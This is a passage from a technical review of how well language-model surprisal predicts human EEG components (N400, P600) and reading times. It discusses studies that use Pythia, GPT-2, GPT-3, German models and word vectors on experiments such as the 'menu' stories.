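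| Measure | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 15.8 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Time before the eyes first leave a word | 16.3 | 14.5 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| N400 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

Surprisal from the last layers was the best predictor of the N400 and the worst predictor of both reading measures. The sentences all came from one collection, so differences in the kind of text can't fully explain why different layers best predict the N400 and reading times.

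The logit lens gave a less clear result for the N400 in these sentences, with its highest gain (57.5) in the earliest layers and a gain of 32.3 in the last layers. For words at the end of a sentence or clause, the best fit was in the last fifth of the layers with both methods. In other N400 datasets, the best layers were sometimes in the middle, and several gains were close to zero in every layer. A regression over all the datasets confirmed that the layers that best fit the N400 were later than those that best fit eye movements (p < 0.001).

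The early layers resemble Michaelov and Levy's short-sequence statistics. Surprisals from early layers correlated more strongly with surprisal from word pairs, while those from later layers were closer to the surprisals of the most accurate model, which uses the context more fully. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that quick measures such as eye movements reflect early, shallow processing in people, and that slower measures reflect fuller use of context. They found that late layers also fit better in the Maze task, where people choose which of two words continues a sentence and so have to consider the context before each choice.

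When the researchers used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better in most settings. They conclude that earlier studies underestimated how human-like large models are. But a model with 64 layers is more likely than a model with 6 to have one that scores high by luck, and choosing the best layer with the same human data used for scoring favors the larger model further. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result for reading times, because typically about 80% of the internal layers of models with a billion parameters or more beat the best final-layer score in their family. However, larger models still did worse in several of the 13 languages in an eye-movement test.

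The final output of a large model is usually a reasonable choice for predicting the N400, although the best layer varies between datasets. It is often a poor choice for predicting reading times, so two studies that rank the same models can reach opposite conclusions if one measured EEG and the other eye movements.

### EEG from five fairy tales

In *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models*, Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for larger models on EEG data. Their data come from DERCo, the public dataset whose averaged responses show a visible P200. Quach's doctoral thesis, *Using EEG Signals to Examine Next-Word Predictability of Language Models in Reading* (2024), describes how the team collected the data and designed the analysis.

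DERCo contains EEG from 22 adult native speakers of English who read five little-known tales by the Brothers Grimm, totaling 2,959 words. Words appeared one at a time, and in the last two tales the neighboring words were visible on either side. Another 500 people, 100 for each tale, saw up to ten words of the story online, typed a guess for the next one, saw the correct word and continued to the end. Between 98% and 100% reported that they had not read the tale before.

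The guessers were right 45% of the time. About a third of the words had a cloze probability of at least 0.5, but 63% of those were function words, which are easy to guess from grammar alone. To check the recordings, Quach compared 989 words that almost nobody guessed with 962 that more than half of the guessers got right. The voltages between 300 and 500 ms differed at all four midline electrodes, so the dataset shows an effect of predictability at the time of the N400.

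The study compared n-gram models with two families of transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. For each model, the team built two encoding models of the EEG, one from surprisal and one from what the thesis calls top-1 prediction, the highest probability the model gives to any next word. They scored each encoding model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and built the same two from the human guesses.

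Only surprisal tracked the ERPs, and mainly for content words, as Frank and colleagues had found for the N400. The failure of top-1 prediction makes sense if the term means, as in the thesis, the highest probability the model gives any next word. Like entropy, that probability is fixed before the word appears, so it can't predict different N400s to "month" and "hour" at the same point in a sentence.

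More advanced models' next-word predictions were more like the human guesses. But Quach and colleagues found that the fit to the ERPs did not improve consistently with size and computing power, which seems to contradict the Pythia results.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The range of models is one likely reason. The largest Pythia model has more than 800 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the published GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models differ by a factor of about 20, from about 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Michaelov and Bergen could also compare the same model at different stages of training. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were trained on different texts, so a difference between the two families may have nothing to do with size.

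When the models tested are similar, the expected improvement is small and noise can hide it. Suppose surprisal from one model has a correlation of 0.020 with single responses, as in the earlier example with 10 µV of noise, and a better model reaches 0.022. With 22 readers and 2,959 words, DERCo has at most about 65,000 responses, so the standard error of each correlation is about 1/√65,000, or 0.004. That is twice the difference between the models. Comparing the models on the same recordings cancels some of this error. If their surprisals correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0018, still almost as large as the improvement of 0.002. An analysis of content words alone would have fewer responses and so a larger standard error. Michaelov and Bergen could detect smaller effects because they tested for a trend over many models and nine studies, one of which had 334 participants.

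The scoring in DERCo may also have hidden differences between models. Quach averaged each model's scores over all electrodes and from 100 ms before each word to 500 ms after it. The N400 window is only a third of that period. Surprisal can't be expected to predict much of the EEG before the word appears, and about 30% of the electrodes showed no effect of predictability between 300 and 500 ms. Including these data reduces the differences between models. The period also ends before the P600, so the scores would not include transformers' advantage over older models in predicting it.

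The type of text may also matter. A model tested on a fairy tale is scored on every word, including many that even a weak model predicts easily, while controlled experiments use words chosen because context makes a difference to them. De Varda and colleagues also used ordinary sentences and found a small gain from a larger GPT-2, which suggests that model size matters less for ordinary sentences than for specially written ones.

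Most of these differences would hide a real improvement, so the DERCo results are fairly weak evidence against the trend in the Pythia study. Larger models might really fit these recordings worse, though, because of memorization. The Grimm tales are out of copyright and widely available online, so the models may have been trained on them, and larger models memorize more text. A model that has memorized a tale gives its words low surprisal, even though the tale was new to nearly everyone who read it for DERCo. Oh and Linzen describe this problem for reading times, and researchers could test for it in EEG by recording responses to stories written after the models were trained.

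## When do surprisal and the N400 disagree?

Larger language models usually predict the N400 better when results are averaged over many sentences, but surprisal makes the wrong prediction for some of them. Researchers find these sentences with controlled experiments that separate how likely a word is to come next from how closely its meaning is related to the words before it (semantic association), although the two normally go together. Surprisal should depend only on likelihood, but the N400 also depends on association, and in some sentences a large change in likelihood has no measurable effect on the N400.

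### The "menu" sentences

Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2019), in *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*, wrote 90 two-sentence German stories, each in three versions. In one of the stories, the first sentence has John entering a restaurant, leaving a restaurant or entering an apartment, depending on the version. In the second sentence, he soon opens the menu.

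The second sentence is always the same, so any difference in the response to "menu" must come from the first. Other people rated how closely "menu" is related to "restaurant" or "apartment" and how plausible each story is up to that word. A third group guessed the word. The table shows averages over all the stories. The last column is the voltage recorded from 21 readers between 300 and 500 ms along the midline of the head.

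| First sentence | Association (1–7) | Plausibility (1–7) | Cloze probability | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the restaurant | 6.32 | 6.28 | 0.38 | 1.12 µV |
| Left the restaurant | 6.32 | 2.42 | 0.13 | 1.17 µV |
| Entered the apartment | 1.56 | 1.93 | 0.008 | −1.91 µV |

"Menu" is only a third as likely after John leaves the restaurant as after he enters it, yet the N400 is almost the same size. It is larger only in the apartment version, where "menu" has little to do with the place.

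The cloze probabilities correspond to surprisals of 1.4 bits for "entered the restaurant", 2.9 for "left the restaurant" and 7.0 for "entered the apartment". The voltage was 3.03 µV lower in the apartment version than in the "entered the restaurant" version, or about 0.54 µV for each of the 5.6 extra bits. At that rate, the 1.5 extra bits after "left the restaurant" should have lowered the voltage by about 0.8 µV. A model would predict the equal voltages that Delogu and colleagues recorded only if it gave "menu" the same probability whether John had just arrived or just left.

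A good next-word predictor shouldn't do this. Suppose "menu" comes next 13% of the time after "left the restaurant", and a model gives it 38%. The extra 25 points come from words that are more likely there, such as "door". If the model splits the rest of its probability among the other words in the right proportions, its average surprisal at that point is 0.22 bits higher than it needs to be. Training reduces this kind of error, so a model that has learned what people do after leaving restaurants will give "menu" a lower probability. The true figure is probably below 13%, because some of the people who guessed the target word had found a sensible way to use it. In a story about a man who had ended a campfire, one of them had him pile up the "remaining wood".

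The equal voltages are weaker evidence than they look because the study had only 21 readers. The statistics for the apartment version imply a standard error of about 0.4 µV. If the comparison between the two restaurant versions was about as noisy, the data could barely rule out a true difference of 0.8 µV.

A later experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension* (Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues, 2025) added stories in which the character opened "the house door", which is unrelated to restaurants but plausible after leaving one. The cloze probability of "menu" fell from 0.50 to 0.04 when the character left the restaurant, which raised its surprisal by 3.6 bits. Among 28 readers, the average voltage in the N400 window was 1.23 µV for related words and −0.98 µV for unrelated ones (p < 0.001). Plausibility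 had no significant effect on this voltage (p = 0.20).

Lizar, Perfetti and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *Does the N400 Also Reflect Semantic Integration?*, suggesting that changing one verb was too subtle. They changed several words between versions while keeping a related word in the first sentence, and found both an N400 effect and a P600 effect. They conclude that the N400 partly reflects the effort of fitting a word into its context. Surprisal is another possible explanation, because a word that is harder to fit in is usually also less likely. The two results could be compatible if association hides small differences in likelihood but not large ones.

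### Role reversals and other mismatches

Researchers first noticed this kind of mismatch in role-reversal sentences, which put suitable words in the wrong roles. In a 2004 experiment that Delogu and colleagues describe, Dutch readers saw sentences with the word order "The javelin has the athletes thrown". The verb produced a larger P600 than in a normal sentence, but not a larger N400.

One explanation is that "javelin" and "athletes" are both associated with throwing, so readers easily retrieve the meaning of "thrown" and have difficulty only when they try to fit it into the sentence. Another is that readers first combine the words into a sensible event, in which the athletes throw the javelin, and then find that the grammar contradicts it. The menu sentences help distinguish these explanations because no rearrangement of "he opened the menu" makes it sensible after "John left the restaurant".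 The N400 effect was still absent, which favors the first explanation.

To find out how common such mismatches are, Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, calculated surprisal for the sentences from eleven published experiments. They used two recurrent networks, one trained on 90 million tokens and the other on a billion. For each experiment, they checked whether the sentence types that differed in the N400 also differed in surprisal. The table shows some of the comparisons, with results that held for both networks.

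| Words compared | N400 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow a "book" / "page" / "sofa" from the library | Smallest for "book", largest for "sofa" | Same order |
| Prosecutors accuse "defendants" / "sheriffs" | Larger for "sheriffs" | Higher for "sheriffs" |
| The boat sailed down the river and "sank" / "coughed" | Larger for "coughed" | Higher for "coughed" |
| "Most" / "few" prosecutors accuse defendants | Larger for "defendants" after "few" | No significant difference |
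| The aunt heard that "she" / "he" had won | No significant difference | Higher for "he" |
| The murder had been "witnessed" / "witnessing" | No significant difference | Higher for "witnessing" |
| Entrusted the recipe "to carrots" / "carrots" | No significant difference | Higher for "carrots" without "to" |

Surprisal and the N400 changed together when words differed in how well their meanings fit the context. With "few", the N400 changed but surprisal did not, and a better language model might correct this by learning what "few" implies. Better models are unlikely to remove the mismatches in the last three rows, because "he" really is less likely than "she" after "the aunt heard that", and "carrots" is less likely without "to". A more accurate model should also give these words higher surprisal.

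The comparison exaggerates some mismatches between surprisal and the N400. EEG is noisy, so a small N400 effect can easily fail to reach significance. A language model gives the same surprisal every time, so even a small difference across a hundred sentences can be significant. "No significant difference" in the table can therefore mean that the original experiment missed a small N400 effect.

Michaelov and Bergen suggest multiplying a model's probability for each possible next word by that word's similarity to the context, then calculating surprisal from the result. This would lower the surprisal of "thrown" after "javelin" and "athletes". It would also make the model worse at predicting text whenever a word related to the context is unlikely to come next.

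### Three German experiments

The recurrent networks of 2020 were weak by later standards. Krieger and colleagues ran a stricter test with three transformers trained on German: a GPT-2 model with 176 million parameters, a larger GPT-2 model with 876 million, and LeoLM, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion. LeoLM was also trained on about 30 times as much German text, so we can't tell from its results whether size or training made the difference.

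The recordings came from three experiments designed to separate association from expectancy, including the "menu" experiment. The "axe" experiment, from *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, had 40 participants and varied the two properties independently. To vary expectancy, the sentence said that someone either sharpened or ate an axe. To vary association, a clause before the word "axe" mentioned either stacking wood or watching a movie. Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2023) ran the "tourist" experiment with 30 people in *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort*. Participants saw a paragraph that repeated the word "tourist" several times, followed by a sentence saying that someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The word became less plausible with each successive verb, while its association with the story stayed equally strong.

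Krieger and colleagues found that adding surprisal to a regression with word frequency and position significantly improved the fit for both the N400 and the P600 in all three experiments. The one exception was that surprisal from the smallest model did not improve the fit for the N400 in the "tourist" experiment. The significance is probably overstated, because the regressions had no random slopes. A regression with labels for the sentence types usually fitted better than one with surprisal, so surprisal did not capture all the differences between sentence types.

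For each sentence type, the table compares the recordings with the average predictions of regressions that had surprisal as their only predictor. For the P600 in the "menu" experiment, it shows the recorded pattern after correcting for overlap with the N400.

| Response and experiment | Recorded pattern | 176 million parameters | 876 million | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N400, "axe" | Larger for unexpected words and for unassociated words | Right order, poor fit | Good match | Good match, but almost no effect of association on expected words |
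| N400, "menu" | Larger only after "apartment" | Good match | Also slightly larger after "left" | Also clearly larger after "left" |
| N400, "tourist" | No differences | Slightly larger for implausible words | Larger for implausible words | Larger for implausible words |
| P600, "axe" | Larger for unexpected words only | Almost no differences | Right, plus a small effect of association | Right, plus a small effect of association |
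| P600, "menu" | Larger after "left" and "apartment" | Almost no differences | Almost no differences | Very slightly larger after "apartment" |
| P600, "tourist" | Grows as plausibility falls | Misses the difference between "weighed" and "signed" | Same miss | Same miss |

Even where the pattern was right, the predicted differences were too small. Some of this shortfall is expected, because regression gives a predictor too small a weight when its values contain errors.

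No single surprisal value per word could have matched both components in the "menu" experiment. At each moment, the regression multiplies surprisal by one weight, so the predicted voltage differences between the versions always have the same ratio:

r = (S_left − S_entered) / (S_apartment − S_entered)

S is the surprisal of "menu" in each version. Matching the N400 requires an r of about 0, because only the apartment version differed from the baseline. Matching the corrected P600 requires an r close to 1, because "left" and "apartment" both produced a larger positive wave. The cloze probabilities give an r of 0.28, which matches neither. A model whose surprisal perfectly predicts the N400 in these stories therefore can't also predict the P600.

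In the "menu" experiment, the smallest model matched the N400 pattern best because it gave "menu" almost the same surprisal after "entered" and "left". Krieger and colleagues suspect that smaller models rely on association when they haven't learned enough about events in the world. The Pythia models show the opposite trend. Most N400 experiments use unexpected words that are also poorly associated with their context, so the average fit over many experiments can improve with model size even as the fit gets worse on rare sentences like those about the menu.

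### Is the P600 a better measure of surprise?

Krieger and colleagues argue that researchers should compare surprisal with the P600, not the N400. In surprisal theory, the reason a word is unexpected doesn't matter, and the P600 grows whether a word is unexpected because of grammar, meaning or the wider situation. Association did not affect the P600 in the "axe" experiment, and the P600 grew in steps with implausibility in the "tourist" experiment.

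Reading times support this argument. In *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021), 31 people read the menu stories at their own pace. They took longer to read "menu" in both implausible versions (435 ms after "left the restaurant" and 451 ms after "entered the apartment") than in the plausible one. Reading times therefore varied with the plausibility of the story, as the corrected P600 did, rather than with association, as the N400 did. The words just before "menu" are the same in all three versions, so the statistics of short word sequences can't explain the slower reading.

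The correction for overlap is a weakness in the argument. Before the correction, the apartment version showed no larger P600 along the midline. The correction recalculates the voltages with association held constant, so for the same reader and electrode, predicted voltages can differ between trials only because the plausibility ratings differ. The corrected P600 must therefore follow plausibility, and comparing it with surprisal mostly tests whether surprisal resembles the ratings.

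Other evidence doesn't depend on the correction. In the 2019 recordings, the apartment version produced a larger positive wave than the baseline at three electrodes at the back of the head (3.19 against 2.30 µV, p = 0.03), where the N400 interfered less. In 2025, Delogu and colleagues again found a larger P600 for implausible words than for plausible ones (2.96 against 1.81 µV on average, p = 0.03). This time the larger P600 also appeared for implausible words unrelated to the context.

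They attribute the change to the task. Readers in the earlier experiments judged whether each story was plausible, while those in 2025 answered unpredictable questions about what they had read, which may have encouraged deeper reading. The study didn't vary the task directly, so this explanation is a plausible guess. If it is right, it creates a problem for using the P600 as a benchmark, because a word's surprisal doesn't depend on the question that follows.

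Other results conflict with this. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Salicchi and Hsu in which association explained differences in the P600 but not in the N400 once the analysis included surprisal. It also cites two studies in which the effect of association on the N400 disappeared when a delay separated the related context from the word. In the menu experiment, association still had an effect even though "menu" appeared more than three seconds after the sentence about the restaurant had left the screen, so a delay alone is not enough to remove the effect.

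The language models also gave the P600 proposal little support, so the evidence for it comes mostly from human ratings. None of the three models reproduced the corrected pattern in the "menu" experiment. Krieger and colleagues report that the largest model captured the P600 best overall, and they expect better models to capture it more fully. But in the "tourist" experiment, the smallest model fit the P600 best overall, and the largest gave its highest average surprisal to the tourist being weighed, not the tourist being signed.

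### Shallow and deep surprisal

The N400 and the P600 may each reflect part of a word's surprisal, in which case choosing one of them may be unnecessary. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, propose that readers first form a rough idea of a word, influenced by what they expected, and then correct it. In one of their examples, "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote," a reader may briefly take "antidote" for "anecdote". The N400 would reflect the effort of forming the rough idea, and the P600 would reflect the effort of correcting it.

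The probability that a reader takes the written word x for some word w is

p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) · e^(−λ·d(w, x))

Here c is the context, and p₀ is the probability that a language model gives w before the reader sees the written word. The distance d(w, x) is larger when w and x differ more in spelling and meaning. The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The parameter λ sets how much the reader uses the written word. At zero, only expectation counts. At moderate values, the reader gets a rough idea of the word, and at very high values the reader always identifies it correctly.

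Surprisal then splits into two parts:

shallow surprisal = Σ p_λ(w) · log₂ [p_λ(w) / p₀(w)]

deep surprisal = surprisal − shallow surprisal

Shallow surprisal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reader's expectations before a word and the rough interpretation they form from a first look at it, so it measures how much that first look changes their interpretation.

Two equally surprising words can have different predicted N400s, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.5, and "antidote" and "hearse" 0.0005 each, so that both have a surprisal of 11.0 bits. Let λ be 1, the distance between "anecdote" and "antidote" 4, and the distance between any other two words 10. A reader who sees "antidote" then takes it for "anecdote" with a probability of 0.95, because "anecdote" is much more likely and looks similar enough. Shallow surprisal is only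 1.2 bits, and deep surprisal is 9.8. A reader who sees "hearse" recognizes it with a probability of 0.92, since no likely word resembles it. Shallow surprisal is 9.6 bits, and deep surprisal is 1.3. "Hearse" should therefore produce a large N400, and "antidote" a small N400 followed by a large P600.

The same reasoning explains some of the mismatches. After "The hearty meal was", "devouring" is easy to mistake for "devoured", so it should produce a small N400 and a large P600. "Devouring" has no such easy correction after "The dusty tabletop was", so it should produce a large N400 there. Readers in a 2005 experiment showed these patterns. In regressions on single trials, shallow surprisal also predicted the N400 slightly better than ordinary surprisal did.

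Li and Futrell used GPT-2 to compute the expectations and had GPT-3 suggest ten corrections for each sentence as the possible misreadings. They chose λ separately for each experiment, picking values from 0.6 to 2 that made the simulated responses resemble the recorded ones. They chose the weight of meaning relative to spelling in the same way. GPT-3's instructions also included an example sentence, "The hearty meal was devouring", from an experiment they then simulated. A good match in these simulations is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

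Role reversals with no misspelled or misplaced word ending remain difficult. Readers of "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served" showed a P600 effect without a larger N400, but the simulation also produced an N400 effect. Li and Futrell attribute this to GPT-2, which assigns such reversals lower surprisal than people's guesses suggest it should. The menu stories, which they did not simulate, would probably be difficult too. To make sense of "he opened the menu", a reader would have to change "left" to "entered" in the previous sentence, and replacing "menu" with a similar-looking word would not help. Shallow surprisal would then stay close to ordinary surprisal and predict an N400 effect that the recordings don't show.

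In this theory, the two parts always add up to surprisal, so among words with the same surprisal, a larger N400 should go with a smaller P600. Li and Futrell found a strong trade-off of this kind in single trials from three experiments. But slow background activity could produce it even if the two processes were unrelated. A drift that makes the whole recording more positive for a second reduces the apparent N400 and increases the apparent P600 in the same trial.

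### Change in the representation of a sentence

The other repair replaces surprisal with a measure of how much a word changes a network's internal state. Brouwer and colleagues built a small recurrent network with one part that retrieves the meaning of each word and another that combines it with the sentence so far. They measured the change in each part:

N400 = 1 − cos(retrievalₜ, retrievalₜ₋₁)

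P600 = 1 − cos(integrationₜ, integrationₜ₋₁)

Retrievalₜ and integrationₜ are the lists of numbers in the network's two parts after it processes word t. The cosine (cos) of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction, so an unchanged state gives a value of zero. The network also has its own surprisal, which depends on how likely the new interpretation of the sentence is given the previous one.

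On simplified versions of the menu stories, the network predicted a larger N400 only for the unassociated version, and a larger P600 and higher surprisal for both implausible versions. The corrected recordings show the same pattern. But the network had a vocabulary of only 16 words and was trained on 160 sentences, and the researchers decided how often each kind of event occurred in them, guided by the human ratings. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent, but the network can't calculate an N400 for a sentence from a newspaper.

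Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, scaled up a related idea to ordinary text. Their Sentence Gestalt model is a recurrent network that learns who did what to whom. As it reads "The boy opened the door", it must answer questions after every word, such as which role "boy" plays or what the boy acts on. Some questions come before the sentence has given the answer, so the network learns to predict the whole event early. They trained it on about 8 million tokens of text labeled with these roles.

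The measure, semantic update, is the average change in the 1,200 numbers that represent the sentence:

update = (1/1200) · Σⱼ |sₜ,ⱼ − sₜ₋₁,ⱼ|

Here sₜ,ⱼ is the jth number after word t. An unlikely word can cause little change if it adds nothing to the event the network already expects. In "Every morning at breakfast, the eggs would only eat", the word "eat" has a high surprisal because eggs don't eat. A network that expects someone to eat the eggs has little to revise, so the update can be small, as the N400 is in readers. An earlier version of the network, which learned a small artificial language, reproduced this result and 15 other N400 effects.

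The same explanation could apply to the menu stories if readers still have a restaurant visit in mind when they reach "menu" and take a moment to remember that John has left. Delogu and colleagues reject this because the P600 shows that readers noticed the problem. But the P600 in their recordings emerged only after about 700 ms, so readers could have treated "menu" as part of a restaurant visit at 400 ms and noticed the mistake later.

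Lopopolo and Rabovsky compared semantic update with surprisal from a similar network trained on the same text to predict the next word. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.16, and each predicted the N400 even after accounting for the other, so semantic update contains information about the N400 that surprisal lacks. But the recordings were Frank and colleagues' responses to sentences from novels, which were not written to separate association from likelihood. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger network correctly predicts the N400 for role reversals or the menu stories. Testing it on those sentences would show whether the small version's success extends to a network trained on ordinary language.

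## Could word statistics other than prediction explain the fit?

The menu stories were written to separate a word's likelihood from its association with the context. In ordinary text, likely words are usually also related to what came before, and they tend to be common and short. The N400 responds to some of these properties whether or not the reader predicts anything, so surprisal could fit the N400 just because it correlates with them.

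### What goes along with surprisal

Word frequency is built into surprisal. If P(w) is the share of all words in a language that are the word w, and c is the context, then

surprisal = −log₂ P(w) − log₂ [P(w | c) / P(w)]

The term −log₂ P(w) is the surprisal the word would have without context, and the rest is the number of bits the context removes. If "paint" and "dog" each make up one word in 10,000, each has a surprisal of 13.3 bits without context. "Don't touch the wet" removes 11.6 bits for "paint" and 4.9 for "dog", leaving the 1.7 and 8.4 bits from the earlier example. Common words produce smaller N400s than rare ones, perhaps just because people retrieve familiar meanings more easily. A reader who ignored the context would therefore still show larger N400s to words with high surprisal.

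Most regressions control for word frequency, but the counts come from a particular collection of text, which may differ from what the readers have read. Surprisal also reflects word frequency in the model's training text, so it can account for part of the frequency effect that the counts miss.

Word length could matter because of how experiments present words. In Frank and colleagues' recordings, a four-letter word disappeared from the screen after 270 ms and a twelve-letter word after 430 ms. The brain also responds when a word disappears, so some of the voltage in the N400 window could depend on length alone. Long words tend to be surprising, so this effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of prediction.

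Position in the sentence has a similar effect. Surprisal tends to be high at the start of a sentence, and voltage can drift over the sentence, for example as readers get ready for its end. Subtracting the voltage just before each word removes much of this drift, but any drift that remains would correlate with surprisal.

Short word sequences are harder to classify. A reader who has often seen "cream and sugar" may process "sugar" easily after "cream and" because they expected it, or because the whole phrase looks familiar once they see "sugar". Surprisal is low in both cases. Goodkind and Bicknell, whom Trott and colleagues cite, found that such local statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal.

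Semantic association is the most serious alternative for the N400. On this account, each word briefly activates features of its meaning, and a later word that shares those features needs less new activation. This involves no prediction, because only words already read play a part. Michaelov and colleagues describe several experiments that support some effect of this kind. "Stars" produced a smaller N400 after "moon" even in the meaningless "When the moon is rusted, it is available to buy many stars". In another experiment, "a robin is not a bird" produced as small an N400 as "a robin is a bird", and both were smaller than when the last word was "vehicle".

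Word association seems to affect the N400 less in sentences than between isolated words. In a 2005 study by Coulson and colleagues, "aluminum" produced a much smaller N400 than an unrelated word when it followed the single word "tin". That difference shrank greatly when "aluminum" ended a sentence in which it made no sense. In sentences, whether the ending made sense affected the N400 far more than whether a related word came before it.

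### GPT-3 against word vectors

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether association explains anything about the N400 that surprisal doesn't. Fifty students read sentences with one of four endings, such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed" followed by "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". "Rest" was the ending that people supplied most often, and endings of this type had an average cloze probability of about 0.50. "Relaxation" is related to "rest" and "sun" is not, but both types of ending had a cloze probability of 0.023 and were equally plausible. Nobody supplied endings like "airlines". The 125 sentences, with four endings each, made 500 items. The researchers measured the N400 at nine electrodes over the middle and back of the head.

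For each ending, the researchers calculated surprisal from the largest version of GPT-3. They used GloVe and fastText, two sets of word vectors, to measure association. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a very large collection of text. Unlike a hidden state, it is the same in every sentence. The similarity score was the cosine between the final word's vector and the average vector of all the words before it.

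Every regression included word frequency and the number of words with nearly the same spelling. The four endings followed the same words, so word position couldn't explain differences between the endings. The table shows how much each predictor improved the fit when the researchers added it alone.

| Predictor | χ² |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 |
| Plausibility ratings | 114.5 |
| Similarity to the context (fastText) | 49.1 |
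| Cloze probability | 31.6 |
| Similarity to the context (GloVe) | 30.6 |

Similarity seemed to have its own effect when cloze was the measure of predictability. Adding the fastText score to a regression with cloze gave a χ² of 31.6, and adding the GloVe score gave 21.0. With GPT-3 surprisal in the regression, adding either score gave a χ² of only 0.4. Adding surprisal to a regression with the fastText score gave a χ² of 77.8, and adding it to one with the GloVe score gave 96.3. Plausibility ratings also added nothing significant to surprisal (χ² = 1.9).

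This is good evidence that frequency and crude association don't explain the fit of surprisal to the N400, but it doesn't show that association has no effect on the N400. GPT-3's surprisal had a correlation of −0.61 with the fastText score, partly because related words are more likely. When two measures overlap that much, the more accurate one can seem to explain an effect that is due to the other. The fastText score is also an imprecise measure because it averages word vectors, which ignores word order and gives "his" as much weight as "vacation".

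The sentences were also poorly suited to detecting an independent effect of association. Endings like "relaxation" and "sun" had similar average scores for similarity to the context, although they differed in how close they were to the best ending. Surprisal may have missed something here, because endings like "relaxation" produced almost the same N400 as the best endings, but GPT-3's surprisal predicted a larger difference. Adding a score for similarity to the best ending gave a χ² of about 4, which was significant only before correction for multiple tests.

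Michaelov and colleagues interpret the N400 as a sign of prediction alone because this is the simplest explanation of their data. They accept that this explanation may not cover sentences like those in the menu stories.

### Ten measures of association in Dutch texts

*Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* made a similar comparison with ordinary texts. It analyzed EEG from 56 people who read Dutch texts of about 600 words at their own pace. For each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, it compared a regression predictor for association, calculated in ten ways, with one for log-probability, averaged over four GPT models.

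Eight of the ten measures used word vectors. Some averaged over all the words in their range and others only over content words, and the range went from a single content word to the whole text so far. Two of the eight halved a word's weight for every four words back. The other two measures used a sentence embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained to represent the meaning of a whole passage.

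The sentence embeddings gave the expected result, a larger N400 for words less associated with the context. Averages of all the word vectors gave the opposite result, and averages of content words gave an effect near zero. Of the ten measures, only the sentence embedding of the current and previous sentences produced any evidence for an effect on the N400 beyond log-probability. That evidence was "anecdotal", meaning that the data were at most three times as probable with an effect as without one. The study calls the results for sentence embeddings reliable, which overstates the evidence. The only reading-time measure with comparable evidence suggested that people read associated words more slowly, the reverse of what most theories predict.

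The evidence against an effect is also weaker than it looks, because of how the study tested for one. It used a Bayes factor, which compares how plausible an effect of exactly zero is before and after seeing the data:

BF₀₁ = p(β = 0 | data) / p(β = 0)

Here β is the weight of association, and Bayes factors above 1 favor no effect. The Bayes factor depends on the prior, the range of effects that the researchers consider possible beforehand. The main prior for the N400 had a standard deviation of 10 µV, and the study also tried 1 and 2 µV. But surprisal changes the N400 by only about 0.2 µV per standard deviation in ordinary sentences. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10 µV with a standard error of 0.05 µV. The Bayes factor is then about 27 with a prior of 10 µV, 2.7 with a prior of 1 µV and 0.6 with a prior of 0.2 µV. The same estimate is therefore strong evidence against association with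 the widest prior and weak evidence for it with the narrowest.

Association is also hard to measure with word vectors in long texts. After 400 words, one more word hardly changes the average vector, so the score reflects the text's general topic at best. In a preliminary test with short sentence pairs, word vectors and sentence embeddings both gave effects in the same direction. If a measure of association doesn't improve on surprisal in a long text, that may be because the measure is poor.

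### What a text-only model can show

Because surprisal overlaps with other properties, Trott and colleagues treat the statistics of text as a baseline that researchers should rule out before crediting an effect to something else, such as experience of the physical world. Suppose implausible words produce a larger N400, and a researcher concludes that readers consult their knowledge of the world. To test this against the baseline, the researcher would fit one regression with surprisal alone and another with surprisal and plausibility. If plausibility doesn't improve the fit, the statistics of text are enough to account for the effect in that experiment.

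Their clearest case is the N400, where GPT-3 surprisal fully accounted for the effects of cloze probability, plausibility and similarity to the context in the two studies by Michaelov and colleagues. The method often gives a different result elsewhere. In one experiment, people read about a character who might not know that someone had moved an object, and then indicated where the character would look for it. A regression with GPT-3's probabilities explained about 33% of the variation between items, while one with the character's knowledge explained about 66%. Surprisal therefore doesn't account for every effect of a sentence's meaning, which makes its success with the N400 more informative.

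GPT-3 learned from text alone, so text must contain enough information to separate "sun" from "airlines" after a sentence about a vacation. The experiment therefore doesn't support theories that require some other source of knowledge for this N400 difference. But it doesn't show that learning from text is necessary, and readers may still use their experience of vacations. People write about vacations as they know them, so a model trained on text and a reader who relies on experience will often agree about which words are likely.

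One objection is that GPT-3 is too good to be a baseline, because it trained on far more text than a person encounters. Trott and colleagues reply that a large model gives an upper limit on what text can explain. If it fails, text is probably not enough, but if it succeeds, researchers can repeat the test with models trained on a more realistic amount. They also recommend models trained only to predict text, because later training on people's ratings of a model's answers adds information that isn't in text statistics.

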